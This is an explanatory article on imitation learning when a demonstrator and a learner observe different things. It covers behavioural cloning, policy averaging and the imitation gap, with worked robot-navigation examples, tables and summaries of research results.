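# When a demonstrator sees more or less than the learner: differences in observation and the sub-optimality of human demonstrations

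## How can a demonstrator and a learner see different things?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, builds a robot controller or other AI system from examples of someone doing the task. A demonstrator, called an "expert" in most of the literature, performs the task while a system records it. An algorithm then uses the recordings to train a learner, which must later do the task on its own. The demonstrator may be another program or a person steering a robot arm by remote control. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains that this approach lets a machine learn a human skill and use it with no human present. Training also usually takes far less time than in reinforcement learning, according to the paper, because a reinforcement learning system finds a good policy by trial and error over thousands or millions of steps.

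The demonstrator and the learner rarely receive the same information. A person can turn their head and feel what they touch. A robot may have one fixed camera, along with joint sensors that measure angles more precisely than any person could judge them. This difference in what the two can observe when they act is called an observability mismatch. Information that the demonstrator uses but the learner will not have when it acts is called privileged information.

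### Three ways to learn from a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. It treats the demonstrator's action as the correct answer for each recorded observation, and uses supervised learning to fit a function from observations to actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) cites ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, as one of the earliest successes. ALVINN drove a vehicle across North America. Its neural network took in a camera image through 30 by 32 input units, passed it through a single hidden layer of five units, and chose a driving action from 30 outputs.

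Inverse reinforcement learning infers the demonstrator's goal as a reward function, a score for states or actions that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. The learner then plans its own actions using that reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car merging onto a crowded freeway. The algorithm uses recordings of human drivers on entry ramps to estimate how a typical driver trades speed against safety, and the car uses the estimate to plan its own merge. A reward function often remains useful after changes in the environment that would make a copied policy useless. However, it is hard to identify because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour.

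DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning, which is that a cloned policy trains only on situations the expert got into. One small mistake can put the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) train a first policy on expert demonstrations. They then let that policy act, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. They tested this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert. When the learner's kart drifts towards the edge of the track, the dataset gains an example of how to steer back.

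### State, observation and belief

A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters for the task. An observation is the information an agent receives, and a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the state and the observation differ. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and a goal lies at one end or the other with equal probability. Suppose each end is ten cells away and the agent can see only one cell in each direction. The state includes which end the goal is at, but the agent can't observe this until it has nearly reached an end.

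Such an agent needs a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed so far. Here the belief starts at one half for each end and stays there while the agent walks right. From the ninth cell it can see the tenth, and the belief jumps to certainty. The standard model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies the states, actions and rewards, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

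new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The agent first works out where its action may have taken it, then gives more weight to the states that would make the new observation likely. An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it brings. The walk to the ninth cell is partly a way to gather information.

In a state s, the expert observes f_E(s) and the learner observes f_L(s). Weihs and colleagues let s include the whole history of the episode, so an observation can cover what an agent remembers as well as what it currently perceives. A policy π limited to an observation function f must do the same thing in any two states that look the same, so if f(s) = f(s′), then π(s) = π(s′). A policy is optimal given its information if it is the best policy that meets this condition.

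In the corridor, an agent that sees every cell always reaches the goal in ten steps. The best policy for an agent with the one-cell view is to pick an end and walk towards it, turning back if the goal is not there. This takes ten steps half the time and 28 the other half (nine out, nine back to the middle and ten more), for an average of 19. A bystander who knew where the goal was would still see this agent set off the wrong way in half of all episodes, and might well think it incompetent.

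Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly*, use the same pair of functions but assume that both are bijective, so every state gives each agent a distinct observation. Neither agent loses information, and every expert policy has exactly one counterpart for the learner. The assumption fits one of their tests fairly well. In that test, the expert plays Atari games from the screen image, while the learner reads the contents of the console's memory. The assumption fits their motivating example less easily. A doctor diagnoses from CT and MRI scans, while the learner has only cheaper instruments. If two diseases look different on a scan but the same on the cheaper instruments, the doctor's policy cannot be translated for the learner. Most problems with observability mismatch come from cases like this, where one function gives the same observation for states that the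 other distinguishes.

### Who misses what

According to Osa and colleagues, the expert may only partially observe the state of the system, its own control inputs (the commands or forces it applies), and the learner's observations. The learner may only partially observe the state, the expert's observations, the expert's control inputs, and its own control inputs. In Arora and Doshi's example of a hidden control input, a robot that watches a person pick fruit cannot see that the hand grips ripe and unripe fruit with different force.

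If an agent's control inputs count as part of the state, the list comes down to four cases. They can overlap in practice.

**An expert who sees more than the learner** can tell apart states that look the same to the learner. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) placed a block outside the initial view of a robot's camera and asked operators to pick it up with the robot's nearer hand. The operators were standing in the room, so they could see the block and reached correctly at once. The policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm in about 50% of 30 trials. When the operators instead made the robot lean over and look before reaching, the resulting policy chose correctly every time. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026), the operator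 could also watch the whole workspace while the robot had only a front-facing camera, which the paper describes as common practice in robotic manipulation.

**The expert sees less.** The learner's sensors can pick up information that the expert lacked. In *HapticWorld*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on recordings of a real robot to predict the next camera image and the torque on each joint. In one configuration, they switched off the force feedback to the operator's hand but still recorded the predicted torque. Without this feedback, an operator wiping a whiteboard in the simulator has to judge by eye whether the eraser is touching the board, which is hard to see. The policy trained on those demonstrations receives torque readings, which give direct evidence of contact.

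**The demonstrator and the learner can each see something the other does not.** In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. In some conditions the display drew the hand as a set of points, and selected points grew brighter within eight centimetres of the mug. No policy received this cue. The operators worked from a flat screen, while one of the policies received a three-dimensional point cloud from a depth camera and the exact angles of the hand's joints. A policy with depth data could still estimate some of what the cue showed, because it could judge the distance to the mug wherever the hand did not block the camera.

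**The learner sees only part of what the expert saw or did.** This can happen even if the learner's own sensors are excellent, because the gap is in the record of the demonstration. Arora and Doshi describe a robot that must cross hallways without being caught by two patrolling robots. The patrollers know their own positions, but walls hide much of their routes from the learner, which has to infer their rewards from fragments of their paths and then predict where they will be. Recordings of manipulation can have similar gaps. Maniformer gives the example of an operator who relies on a side view to close a gripper, while the dataset keeps only a front view in which the object is blocked, so the recorded action appears to have no cause.

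Osa and colleagues also list the expert's ignorance of what the learner observes, which can make any of these worse. A person who guides a robot's arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) can't adapt the demonstration to the robot's camera view without knowing what it shows.

### Errors of skill and other neighbouring problems

Demonstrations can also be bad because the demonstrator is bad at the task. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) propose that a robot estimate a person's expertise together with their goal. A demonstrator makes an error of skill when they fail to do what their information supports. The agent that walks the wrong way down the corridor doesn't make this kind of error, because it acts correctly on the information it has.

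The mug experiment varies both skill and view. Four experts and six novices worked with the same realistic picture of the robot hand. The experts succeeded in 360 of 400 trials and the novices in 320 of 600. Since both groups had the same view, this gap reflects skill. Another six novices, assigned at random from the same pool and with the same training, saw the hand as points with the thumb and index finger emphasised, and they succeeded in 441 of 600. The groups were small, individual novices varied a great deal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues ran no statistical tests, so the sizes of the gaps are rough. Still, the comparison suggests a practical check, which is to give the demonstrator the missing information and see whether the behaviour improves.

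Clumsy equipment can also make demonstrations worse. The Maniformer team added demonstrations with pauses and detours, like those caused by lag and awkward controls, to a training set. When these replaced 80% of the demonstrations, the average path of the demonstrated wrist movements grew by 0.215 metres and the trained policy's path by 0.194 metres, so the policy kept about 90% of the useless motion even though nothing relevant was hidden from it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes noisy demonstrators from competent ones limited by their interface, such as a person using a joystick that moves only some of the joints at a time. That person may be doing as well as the joystick permits, much as the corridor agent does as well as its view permits, but the person lacks actions rather than information.

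Differences in body are separate from differences in observation, because they can cause problems even when the demonstrator and learner have identical cameras. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a wheeled robot that learns to navigate from a legged robot or a human. The wheeled robot may be unable to reproduce some of the movements it sees. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by estimating which movements are feasible.

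Distribution shift, the drift into unfamiliar states that DAgger was designed for, can also occur when the demonstrator and learner observe the same things. Ross and colleagues show that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With one error per thousand and 50 steps, that is up to 2.5 mistakes, against 0.05 if errors did not compound. DAgger can reduce the growth to roughly linear in T when the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. It does this by collecting more of the expert's answers, but if the expert bases them on something the learner cannot see, the new answers have the same defect as the old ones.

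### Optimal for whom, given what?

Much of the field assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on this most openly, because it infers the goal for which the observed behaviour would be best. According to Arora and Doshi, the most popular approach models the expert as an agent that knows the state and follows an optimal policy for it. They also describe an alternative by Choi and Kim, who model the expert as a POMDP agent that chooses the best action given its belief. Under the first model, an agent that first walks nine steps away from the goal in the corridor must have wanted to take those steps, while under the second it may have been searching.

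Behavioural cloning needs no theory of the expert's goals, but anyone who uses it to get good performance assumes that the expert's actions are also good actions for the learner. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on training robots to search for objects, warns that even a high-performing expert may not give the best supervision to a student with partial information. Weihs and colleagues define their teacher as optimal among policies restricted to what the teacher observes, but not necessarily among all policies.

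"The expert is optimal" can mean that no policy would do better, that no policy with the expert's observations would do better, or that the learner could do no better than to copy the expert. The second claim is often a fair approximation for a skilled demonstrator, but it does not imply either of the others. An expert who steers around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect may be acting perfectly, and the detour may still be the wrong thing for the robot to learn. Whether a learner should copy an action, correct it or infer a goal from it depends on which of these claims is true.

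## What does a learner copy when the demonstrator sees more?

In an example from Osa and colleagues, a person goes around an obstacle that the robot cannot observe. The robot learns to make the same detour and keeps making it when nothing is in the way.

The harm this does depends on how often the obstacle is there. In an invented example, the direct route takes 10 seconds and the detour takes 14. A collision adds 50 seconds, so the direct route takes 60 if the obstacle is in the way. The person can see the obstacle and always picks the faster route. The robot's sensors cannot detect the obstacle, and it has to choose a route before it sets off.

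If the obstacle was there in every demonstration, the robot learns to detour every time. It wastes four seconds whenever the route is clear, which is a fairly mild failure.

The result is much worse if the obstacle was there in half of the demonstrations and will be there in half of the robot's own runs. The person detoured in half of the recordings and went straight in the other half, and nothing in the robot's observations distinguishes the two. Behavioural cloning then produces a robot that detours at random half the time, whether or not it needs to. Four outcomes are equally likely:

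| | Robot detours | Robot goes direct |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present | 14 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Route clear | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |

The robot averages 24.5 seconds, and the person averages 12. Without the sensor, the robot would average 14 if it always detoured, so the missing sensor accounts for only 2 seconds of the 12.5-second difference. The robot loses the other 10.5 seconds by copying someone who can see the obstacle.

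### What the robot should have done

If the obstacle is there with probability p, the direct route takes 10 + 50p seconds on average. A robot that can't see the obstacle should detour when 50p is more than 4, that is, when p is above 0.08. If the obstacle is there in one run out of ten, the person is right to go straight in the other nine, but the robot should detour every time.

The copying robot detours with probability p, so its average time is 10 + 54p − 50p² seconds. The table compares this with the person's average and with the best possible average for a robot without the sensor.

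| Runs with an obstacle | Person | Copying robot | Best without the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 14.9 | 14 |
| 20% | 10.8 | 18.8 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 24.5 | 14 |
| 90% | 13.6 | 18.1 | 14 |
| 100% | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Copying the person barely hurts the robot's performance when the obstacle is almost never or almost always there, because the person then does nearly the same thing every time. It hurts most when p, the probability that the obstacle is there, is close to one half and the person's choice is hardest to predict from what the robot observes.

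A robot could avoid the randomness by always taking the route that the person took more often. This works if the obstacle is there more than half the time, but for any p between 0.08 and 0.5, the more common route is slower on average. At p = 0.4, this robot always goes straight and averages 30 seconds, compared with 23.6 seconds if it chose at random in the person's proportions.

At p = 0.5, the robot whose demonstrations all included an obstacle would do better than the robot whose demonstrations matched the conditions it later met. The first robot always detours, which happens to be the best policy without the sensor. This is luck, because if a collision added only five seconds, the best policy without the sensor would be to go straight every time.

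### Policy averaging

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call policy averaging. Write π_E(a | s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and μ for the distribution of states in the training data. The learner observes o = f_L(s). Its copy of the expert is then

π_copy(a | o) = E_μ[π_E(a | S) | f_L(S) = o] = Σ_s P_μ(s | o) · π_E(a | s)

The learner copies the expert's action probabilities, averaged over all the states that could have produced the learner's observation and weighted by how common those states are in the training data. In the obstacle example, two states produce the same observation. The expert always detours in one and never in the other, so the learner detours with probability p, the share of the training data that comes from the first state.

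The proof is short. The usual loss for behavioural cloning with a choice of discrete actions is cross-entropy, also called log loss. For a single state it is

−Σ_a π_E(a | s) · log π(a | o)

If the expert always takes the same action in that state, this is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to that action. Now group the training states by what the learner observes. The learner has to use the same action probabilities, q(a), for every state in a group, so log q(a) does not vary within the group and can come outside the average over states. The average loss for the group is therefore

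−Σ_a p̄(a) · log q(a), where p̄(a) = Σ_s P_μ(s | o) · π_E(a | s)

The loss for any q is higher than the loss for q = p̄ by Σ_a p̄(a) · log(p̄(a)/q(a)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p̄ and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same (Gibbs' inequality). The loss is therefore lowest when q is the averaged policy, p̄.

The proof assumes that the learner can represent every policy its observations allow and that training finds the exact minimum. A larger network or a better optimiser can bring a real learner closer to those assumptions, but this only brings it closer to the average.

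In the obstacle example with p = 0.5, a robot that detours half the time has a log loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. A robot that detours 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31. One that always detours has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to what the person did in half of the demonstrations. But the always-detouring robot is ten seconds faster on average than the robot with the lowest loss.

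Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and this averaged copy the imitation gap. The gap is a difference in behaviour, so it can exist without much loss of performance. Some privileged information produces no gap. A person may see the colour of a mug that the robot sees only in black and white, but if the person would grip a red mug and a blue one in the same way, averaging over colour changes nothing. There is also no gap if the learner can work out the missing fact. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods in which a language model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, counts privileged information as safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when it is on its own.

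### The costs that an informed expert never reveals

The average reflects how often the expert does each thing, but not how much time a mistake would add. Suppose a collision added 500 seconds instead of 50. The person never collides with anything, so they would behave as before, and the robot would learn the same policy from them. But its average time at p = 0.5 would rise from 24.5 seconds to 137, and the point at which a robot without the sensor should start to detour would fall from p = 0.08 to p = 0.008.

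Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, give a simple game with the same problem. There are two doors, and each is the correct one half the time. Opening the left door when it is correct earns 2, opening the right door when it is correct earns 1, and opening the wrong door earns nothing. A teacher who knows the answer opens the correct door every time and averages 1.5. The student learns to open each door half the time and averages 0.75, though it would average 1 by always opening the left door. The teacher has no reason to favour the left door, so its choices don't reflect the higher reward there. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to information lost when the objective changes from earning rewards to matching a policy.

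### Averaging two paths into a third

So far the robot has chosen between two named routes, but many robot policies output a number, such as a steering angle or a position. Osa and colleagues list squared error as a standard loss for training these policies, and a learner trained with it averages the demonstrated actions themselves.

Suppose the robot has to choose how far to the side it will be as it passes the place where the obstacle may stand. The direct route is 0 metres to the side and the detour is 1 metre. The obstacle blocks anything closer than 0.6 metres. If half of the demonstrations took each route, a robot that outputs c has an average squared error of

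½c² + ½(1 − c)²

This is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either route the person used. The robot therefore learns a path half a metre to the side, which the person never took. This path is longer than the direct route and still hits the obstacle every time the obstacle is there. The robot collides in half of its runs and averages at least 35 seconds, worse than the robot that picks a route at random. Absolute error, another loss on the same list, is smallest at the median, which here is the more common of the two routes.

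Squared error can also cause collisions when the person and the robot see the same things. If a person passes a visible obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average path goes straight into it. Engineers can fix this by having the policy output probabilities for several distinct paths, since either side is safe. That doesn't fix the case where only the person can see the obstacle, because a robot that picks at random between going straight and going around will still sometimes go straight when the way is blocked.

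### Why more demonstrations do not help

More demonstrations give the learner a better estimate of the average. With 100 demonstrations and p = 0.5, the share that contain a detour is typically within about five percentage points of one half, which puts the robot's average time within about a second of 24.5 seconds. With 10,000 demonstrations, it is typically within a tenth of a second of 24.5. More demonstrations can't bring the robot's average time down to 14 seconds, because the extra time isn't caused by a lack of data.

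The same limit appears in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), where a student learns which measurement to take next from a teacher that already knows the right answer to the case. The teacher may act differently in cases that look the same to the student. A student that always responds the same way to the same observation can do no better than predict the teacher's most common action for that observation, which puts a ceiling on how often the two can agree. The paper estimates this ceiling by grouping cases that look similar to the student and checking how often the teacher's actions agree within each group. Changing the student's architecture or optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, because it depends only on how much the teacher's actions vary between cases the student cannot tell apart.

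An engineer can use an estimate like this to anticipate an imitation gap before any training. However, a learner's agreement with the demonstrator is a poor measure of its performance. If the obstacle is there in 20% of runs, a robot that always goes straight agrees with the demonstrator 80% of the time and averages 20 seconds per run, while one that always detours agrees only 20% of the time but averages 14 seconds.

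A better sensor narrows the gap, but it may have to be very good to close it. Suppose the robot gets a sensor that detects the obstacle in four out of five cases and never gives a false alarm. With p = 0.5, the robot copies the person correctly whenever the sensor fires. When the sensor does not fire, there is still a one in six chance that the obstacle is there, so the person detoured in one sixth of the demonstrations that look like this to the robot. The robot therefore detours in one sixth of these cases, although it should detour in all of them. It averages 16.2 seconds, compared with 24.5 without the sensor, but it would average 14 by ignoring both the sensor and the person and always detouring.

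*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves a similar point with a problem that has one decision, two states, two actions and two possible observations. The observations meet a condition called γ-observability, which guarantees a minimum amount of information about the state, but one of them still leaves both states equally likely. The informed expert takes a different action in each state, so after that observation the copy picks between the two actions at random, while the best policy for the learner takes the same action every time.

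Keeping a history of observations can help the learner, because it may then be able to tell apart states that look the same at one moment. If it can, it averages the demonstrator's behavior over fewer states.

### Actions that an informed expert never takes

Weihs and colleagues draw policy averaging as a triangle. Each corner is the expert's policy in one of three states that look the same to the learner. The learner's copy is a point inside the triangle, and its position depends on how common each state is. The copy can therefore only mix actions that the expert takes in at least one of those states.

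Some actions are useful only to someone who lacks a piece of information, so an expert who has that information will never demonstrate them. This is a separate problem from taking the expert's actions in the wrong proportions. Suppose the robot could take one second to reach forward and feel whether the way is clear. With p = 0.5, it would then average 13 seconds, compared with 14 if it always detoured. The person can already see whether the way is clear and never reaches forward, so no number of demonstrations will include this action.

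Li and colleagues use the classic TigerDoor problem to show how much reward a student can lose when the teacher's demonstrations leave out information gathering. Two doors are equally likely to be correct, and opening the correct one earns 1. The agent can also listen, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and reveals the correct door. The student's best policy is to listen and then open that door, earning 0.9. The teacher already knows the answer, so it never listens and earns 1. A student trained to imitate the teacher opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average. It therefore earns 0.5 less than the teacher, although listening would have reduced the gap to 0.1.

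The teacher could still teach half of what the student needs. If the student listened and then asked what to do next, the teacher would point to the correct door, and the student would have the information to make sense of the answer. But the teacher will never recommend listening.

#### Poisoned Doors

The expert may also leave out a safe option that it doesn't need. Weihs and colleagues show this with a game called Poisoned Doors, in which the agent faces at least three doors. The first door has a reward of 1 behind it and opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode. The other doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a reward of −2.

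The expert knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it at once. An agent without this knowledge should enter the code and take the reward of 1, because a random choice among the other doors is a bad bet. An imitator makes exactly that bet. It has seen the expert open each of the other N − 1 doors equally often, so it opens one of them at random. It finds the good door with probability 1/(N − 1) and a poisoned one with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), which gives an expected return of

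2/(N − 1) − 2(N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

With three doors this is 0, with four about −0.67, and with ten about −1.56. It approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The best uninformed policy earns 1 however many doors there are, and the expert earns 2.

In this game, an agent that knows the code doesn't need to search for information during an episode. The first door is a hedge against uncertainty, so an expert with no uncertainty has no reason to use it.

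Weihs and colleagues also trained agents on the game with four doors and a ten-digit code in which each digit was 0, 1 or 2. Pure imitation scored −0.59, slightly higher than the −0.67 that the formula gives, probably because the reported scores are the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, the score of an agent that avoids the poisoned doors but never finds the code. This is unsurprising, since there are 59,049 possible codes and a wrong one earns nothing.

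Combining imitation with reinforcement learning scored −0.17, worse than reinforcement learning alone. Engineers often begin with imitation so that the agent has a reasonable policy to improve on. Here, imitation teaches the agent to open the wrong doors, which it has to unlearn before it can start looking for the code.

#### Lighthouse

The corridor problem in the previous section is an example of what Weihs and colleagues call 1D-Lighthouse. The general version has N cells on each side of the start, and the agent sees i cells in each direction and remembers everything it has seen and done. The earlier case had N = 10 and i = 1, and the expert averaged 10 steps while the best policy available to the agent averaged 19.

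An agent that imitates the fully informed expert does far worse. Until the agent sees an end of the corridor, the goal is equally likely to be on either side. The expert goes left in half of the states that look the same to the agent, and right in the other half. The agent learns the average of these actions, which is called policy averaging, so it moves left or right with equal probability at each step until it sees one end. It then heads directly for the goal.

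A random walk of this kind takes k² steps on average to get k cells away from where it began. The agent has to get nine cells from the middle to see an end, which takes 81 steps. It then needs one more step if the goal is there and 19 if it isn't, for an average of 10. The total is 91 steps. The general formulas are:

- N steps for the expert
- N + (N − i) steps for the best policy with a view of i cells
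- N + (N − i)² steps for the agent that copies the expert

When the corridor has 100 cells on each side and the agent has a view of one cell, the best policy takes 199 steps on average and the copy takes 9,901. If the agent can see both ends, all three formulas give the same answer.

Choosing at random does no harm on the first step, because left and right are equally good for an agent that doesn't know where the goal is. But the agent chooses at random again at every later step, whereas a sensible searcher picks a direction and keeps to it. The informed expert also keeps to one direction, but only because it knows that the goal is there.

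These results assume, as Weihs and colleagues do in their formal treatment, that the training data cover all states evenly, including those in which an agent has wandered about. If the data came only from the expert's own walks, an agent that remembers its moves would find that a first step to the right is always followed by another step to the right. It would correctly choose a side at random and keep going. But half the time it would reach an end with no goal. The expert never does this, so no demonstration would show the agent that it should turn round.

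Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which they varied how far the teacher and the student could see. For each pairing, they trained 25 students by behavioural cloning and tested each on 200 episodes. Students did almost as well as their view allowed when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly further. A teacher with the student's view has to search for the goal, so the student can learn from it how to search. The widest differences in view did not always produce the worst students. Weihs and colleagues suggest that this is because the states an agent visits change as it learns, while the theory holds them fixed.

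Their larger experiments, in realistic simulations of homes, fit the same pattern. In one task the agent had to reach a point whose coordinates it knew. Imitation succeeded in 76.7% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 79.0%, though imitation found shorter paths. In another task the agent had to find an object of a given type without knowing where it was, and imitation succeeded in only 13.6% of episodes, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning. The second task requires the agent to explore, which an expert that knows the shortest path doesn't need to do. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the need to recognise the object, so the imitation gap may not explain the whole difference.

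### "Impossibly good" experts

Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call an expert impossibly good when its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy could without that information. They use the name because no learning algorithm can reproduce the expert's behaviour from the learner's observations. The person in the obstacle example is impossibly good, since they average 12 seconds and anyone who can't see the obstacle averages at least 14, whichever route they take. A learner can still aim for the best policy its own information allows, which here means always taking the detour.

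Walsman and colleagues set out criteria that an expert must meet for the learner to recover this policy from the expert's advice alone. When an expert doesn't meet them, the learner also needs rewards from the environment. Both their ELF Distillation algorithm and the ADVISOR algorithm of Weihs and colleagues use such rewards.

When a learner remembers its whole history, minimises log loss, and has training data covering the situations it gets into, policy averaging makes it give some probability to every action the expert takes in any of the states that look the same to the learner. The copy is therefore as good as it can be only if each of those actions is a best choice given what the learner knows. The expert may act differently in different states, as long as those actions are equally good given the learner's information.

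The person fails this condition when p = 0.5, because they sometimes go straight and a robot without the sensor never should. The teacher in TigerDoor also fails it, because both of its actions are worse for the student than listening. The expert in Lighthouse meets the condition on the first step, when either direction is acceptable. The expert fails it on the second step if the data include states where the agent has already moved away from the goal, because the expert tells the agent to turn back when a searcher should keep going.

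Imitating an expert can be safe even when the learner can't match the expert's performance. Suppose the task is to guess the result of a coin toss that the learner can't see, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. An expert that sees the coin always earns 1, but the learner can't average more than 0.5. A learner that imitates this expert guesses at random and averages 0.5, so imitation doesn't lower its reward.

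An expert can also be unsafe to imitate even when they do no better than the learner could. Suppose a building has two doors, one of which is locked each day, and an open passage that takes just as long to walk through as either door. A person who knows which door is unlocked uses it, and does no better than a robot that always takes the passage. But a robot that copies this person without knowing which door is unlocked picks one at random and finds it locked half the time. How far the expert outperforms the learner is therefore a poor guide to whether imitation is safe.

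An expert with more information can still be useful, because it performs better and can find better ways to recover from mistakes. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trains language-model agents with help from an expert that has privileged information. Its guarantee for the trained agent depends on how well the expert performs and on how closely any policy available to the agent could match the expert's actions. There is a trade-off between the two, because an expert that uses more privileged information performs better but is harder to match. The paper compromises by using an expert that acts as much like the fully informed one as possible while staying within a set distance of what an uninformed expert would do. In the obstacle example, an expert held close to the uninformed policy would usually take the detour even when it could see that the way was clear.

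## What happens when the demonstrator sees less than the learner?

Suppose the robot can detect the obstacle and the person can't. As before, the direct route takes 10 seconds, the detour takes 14, and a collision adds 50. If the obstacle is there in 20% of runs, the direct route averages 20 seconds for someone who can't tell when it is blocked, so the person is right to detour every time. A robot that used its sensor would detour only when the obstacle was there and would average 10.8 seconds. But every demonstration contains a detour, whether or not the sensor detected an obstacle, so behavioural cloning produces a robot that always detours and takes 14 seconds.

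The person's behaviour is optimal given their information, but the robot loses 3.2 seconds per run by copying it. The size of the loss depends on how often the obstacle is there:

| Runs with an obstacle | Person, and the robot that copies them | Robot that uses its sensor | Lost by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 8% | 14 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 14 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 14 | 12 | 2 |
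| 90% | 14 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

In the 2% case, the person is right to go straight every time and accept an occasional collision. The robot copies this too, so it drives into an obstacle that its own sensor has detected.

If the learner can work out everything the demonstrator observed, policy averaging does no damage, because any two situations that look the same to the learner also looked the same to the demonstrator, who treated them alike. The imitation gap is zero, so a perfect copy does as well as the demonstrator. Imitation then mostly limits the learner to the demonstrator's level, whereas copying an expert who sees more can leave it far below what it could have managed alone.

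The learner may also copy a search that it doesn't need. If the person could reach forward and feel for the obstacle in one second, they would do so and average 11.8 seconds. The robot would learn to reach forward too, even though its sensor already showed whether the obstacle was there. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* advises data collectors to remove wasted motion from demonstrations but keep purposeful information gathering. This is good advice when the robot needs the information, but a movement that informs only the operator is wasted motion for the robot.

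### Guiding the arm by hand

Osa and colleagues warn that a grasp demonstrated through kinesthetic teaching may be sub-optimal for the robot if the teacher doesn't see what the robot observes. Suppose two grasps on a jug look equally good to the teacher, but one of them puts the gripper between the robot's wrist camera and the handle. If the teacher chooses that grasp, they can still see the handle from the side, but the robot loses sight of it just as it needs to close its fingers. The teacher also may not notice that a pose leaves the robot's elbow almost fully extended, with little room to correct a mistake, though the robot's joint sensors may show this.

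The recording often lacks the control inputs too, according to Osa and colleagues, since the teacher's hand supplies much of the force.

A remote operator can see less than the robot because information reaches the operator late. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes an operator with lagging video who notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up and then corrects. The robot's joint sensors registered the overshoot at once, so a policy with those readings doesn't need to wait. The Maniformer team recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds, and warns that a smoothing filter that takes under a millisecond to compute can still add over 200 milliseconds of lag. In the team's experiment with added detours, the policy that kept most of the extra distance also took 29% longer, but kept only 45% of the extra jerkiness.

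A robot can sometimes allow for what its teacher missed. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) proposes that the robot interpret a demonstration from the teacher's point of view. For example, a person might put every red block they can see into a box while another sits behind a screen, visible only to the robot. A robot that assumes the person saw every block has to find a rule that excludes the hidden one. If it works out what the person could see, the simple rule "put the red blocks in the box" fits. To do this, the robot needs to know where the person was and what kept them from seeing the block, which is easier to determine when the cause is a screen than when it is a lapse of attention.

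### People with a restricted field of view

Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, try to estimate what a demonstrator could see from how they moved. They model two things separately: a policy that chooses actions from observations, and a view with a certain range, a certain angle and a certain chance of noticing an obstacle inside it. If the view has parameters θ, the probability that an agent in state x takes action u is

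P(u | x; θ) = Σ_z P(z | x; θ) · π(u | z)

The sum runs over every observation z the agent might have had. To find the θ that makes the recorded movements most likely, the method tries random values, keeps the best and samples new ones near them.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, with 500 trajectories for each of four views. They estimated a 30-degree cone of vision as exactly 30 degrees and a 45-degree cone as 47, but a 90-degree cone as 67, even though their estimate of its range was within 1%. In a separate test, they estimated the chance of noticing an obstacle as 0.22, 0.44, 0.61 and 0.83, when the true values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

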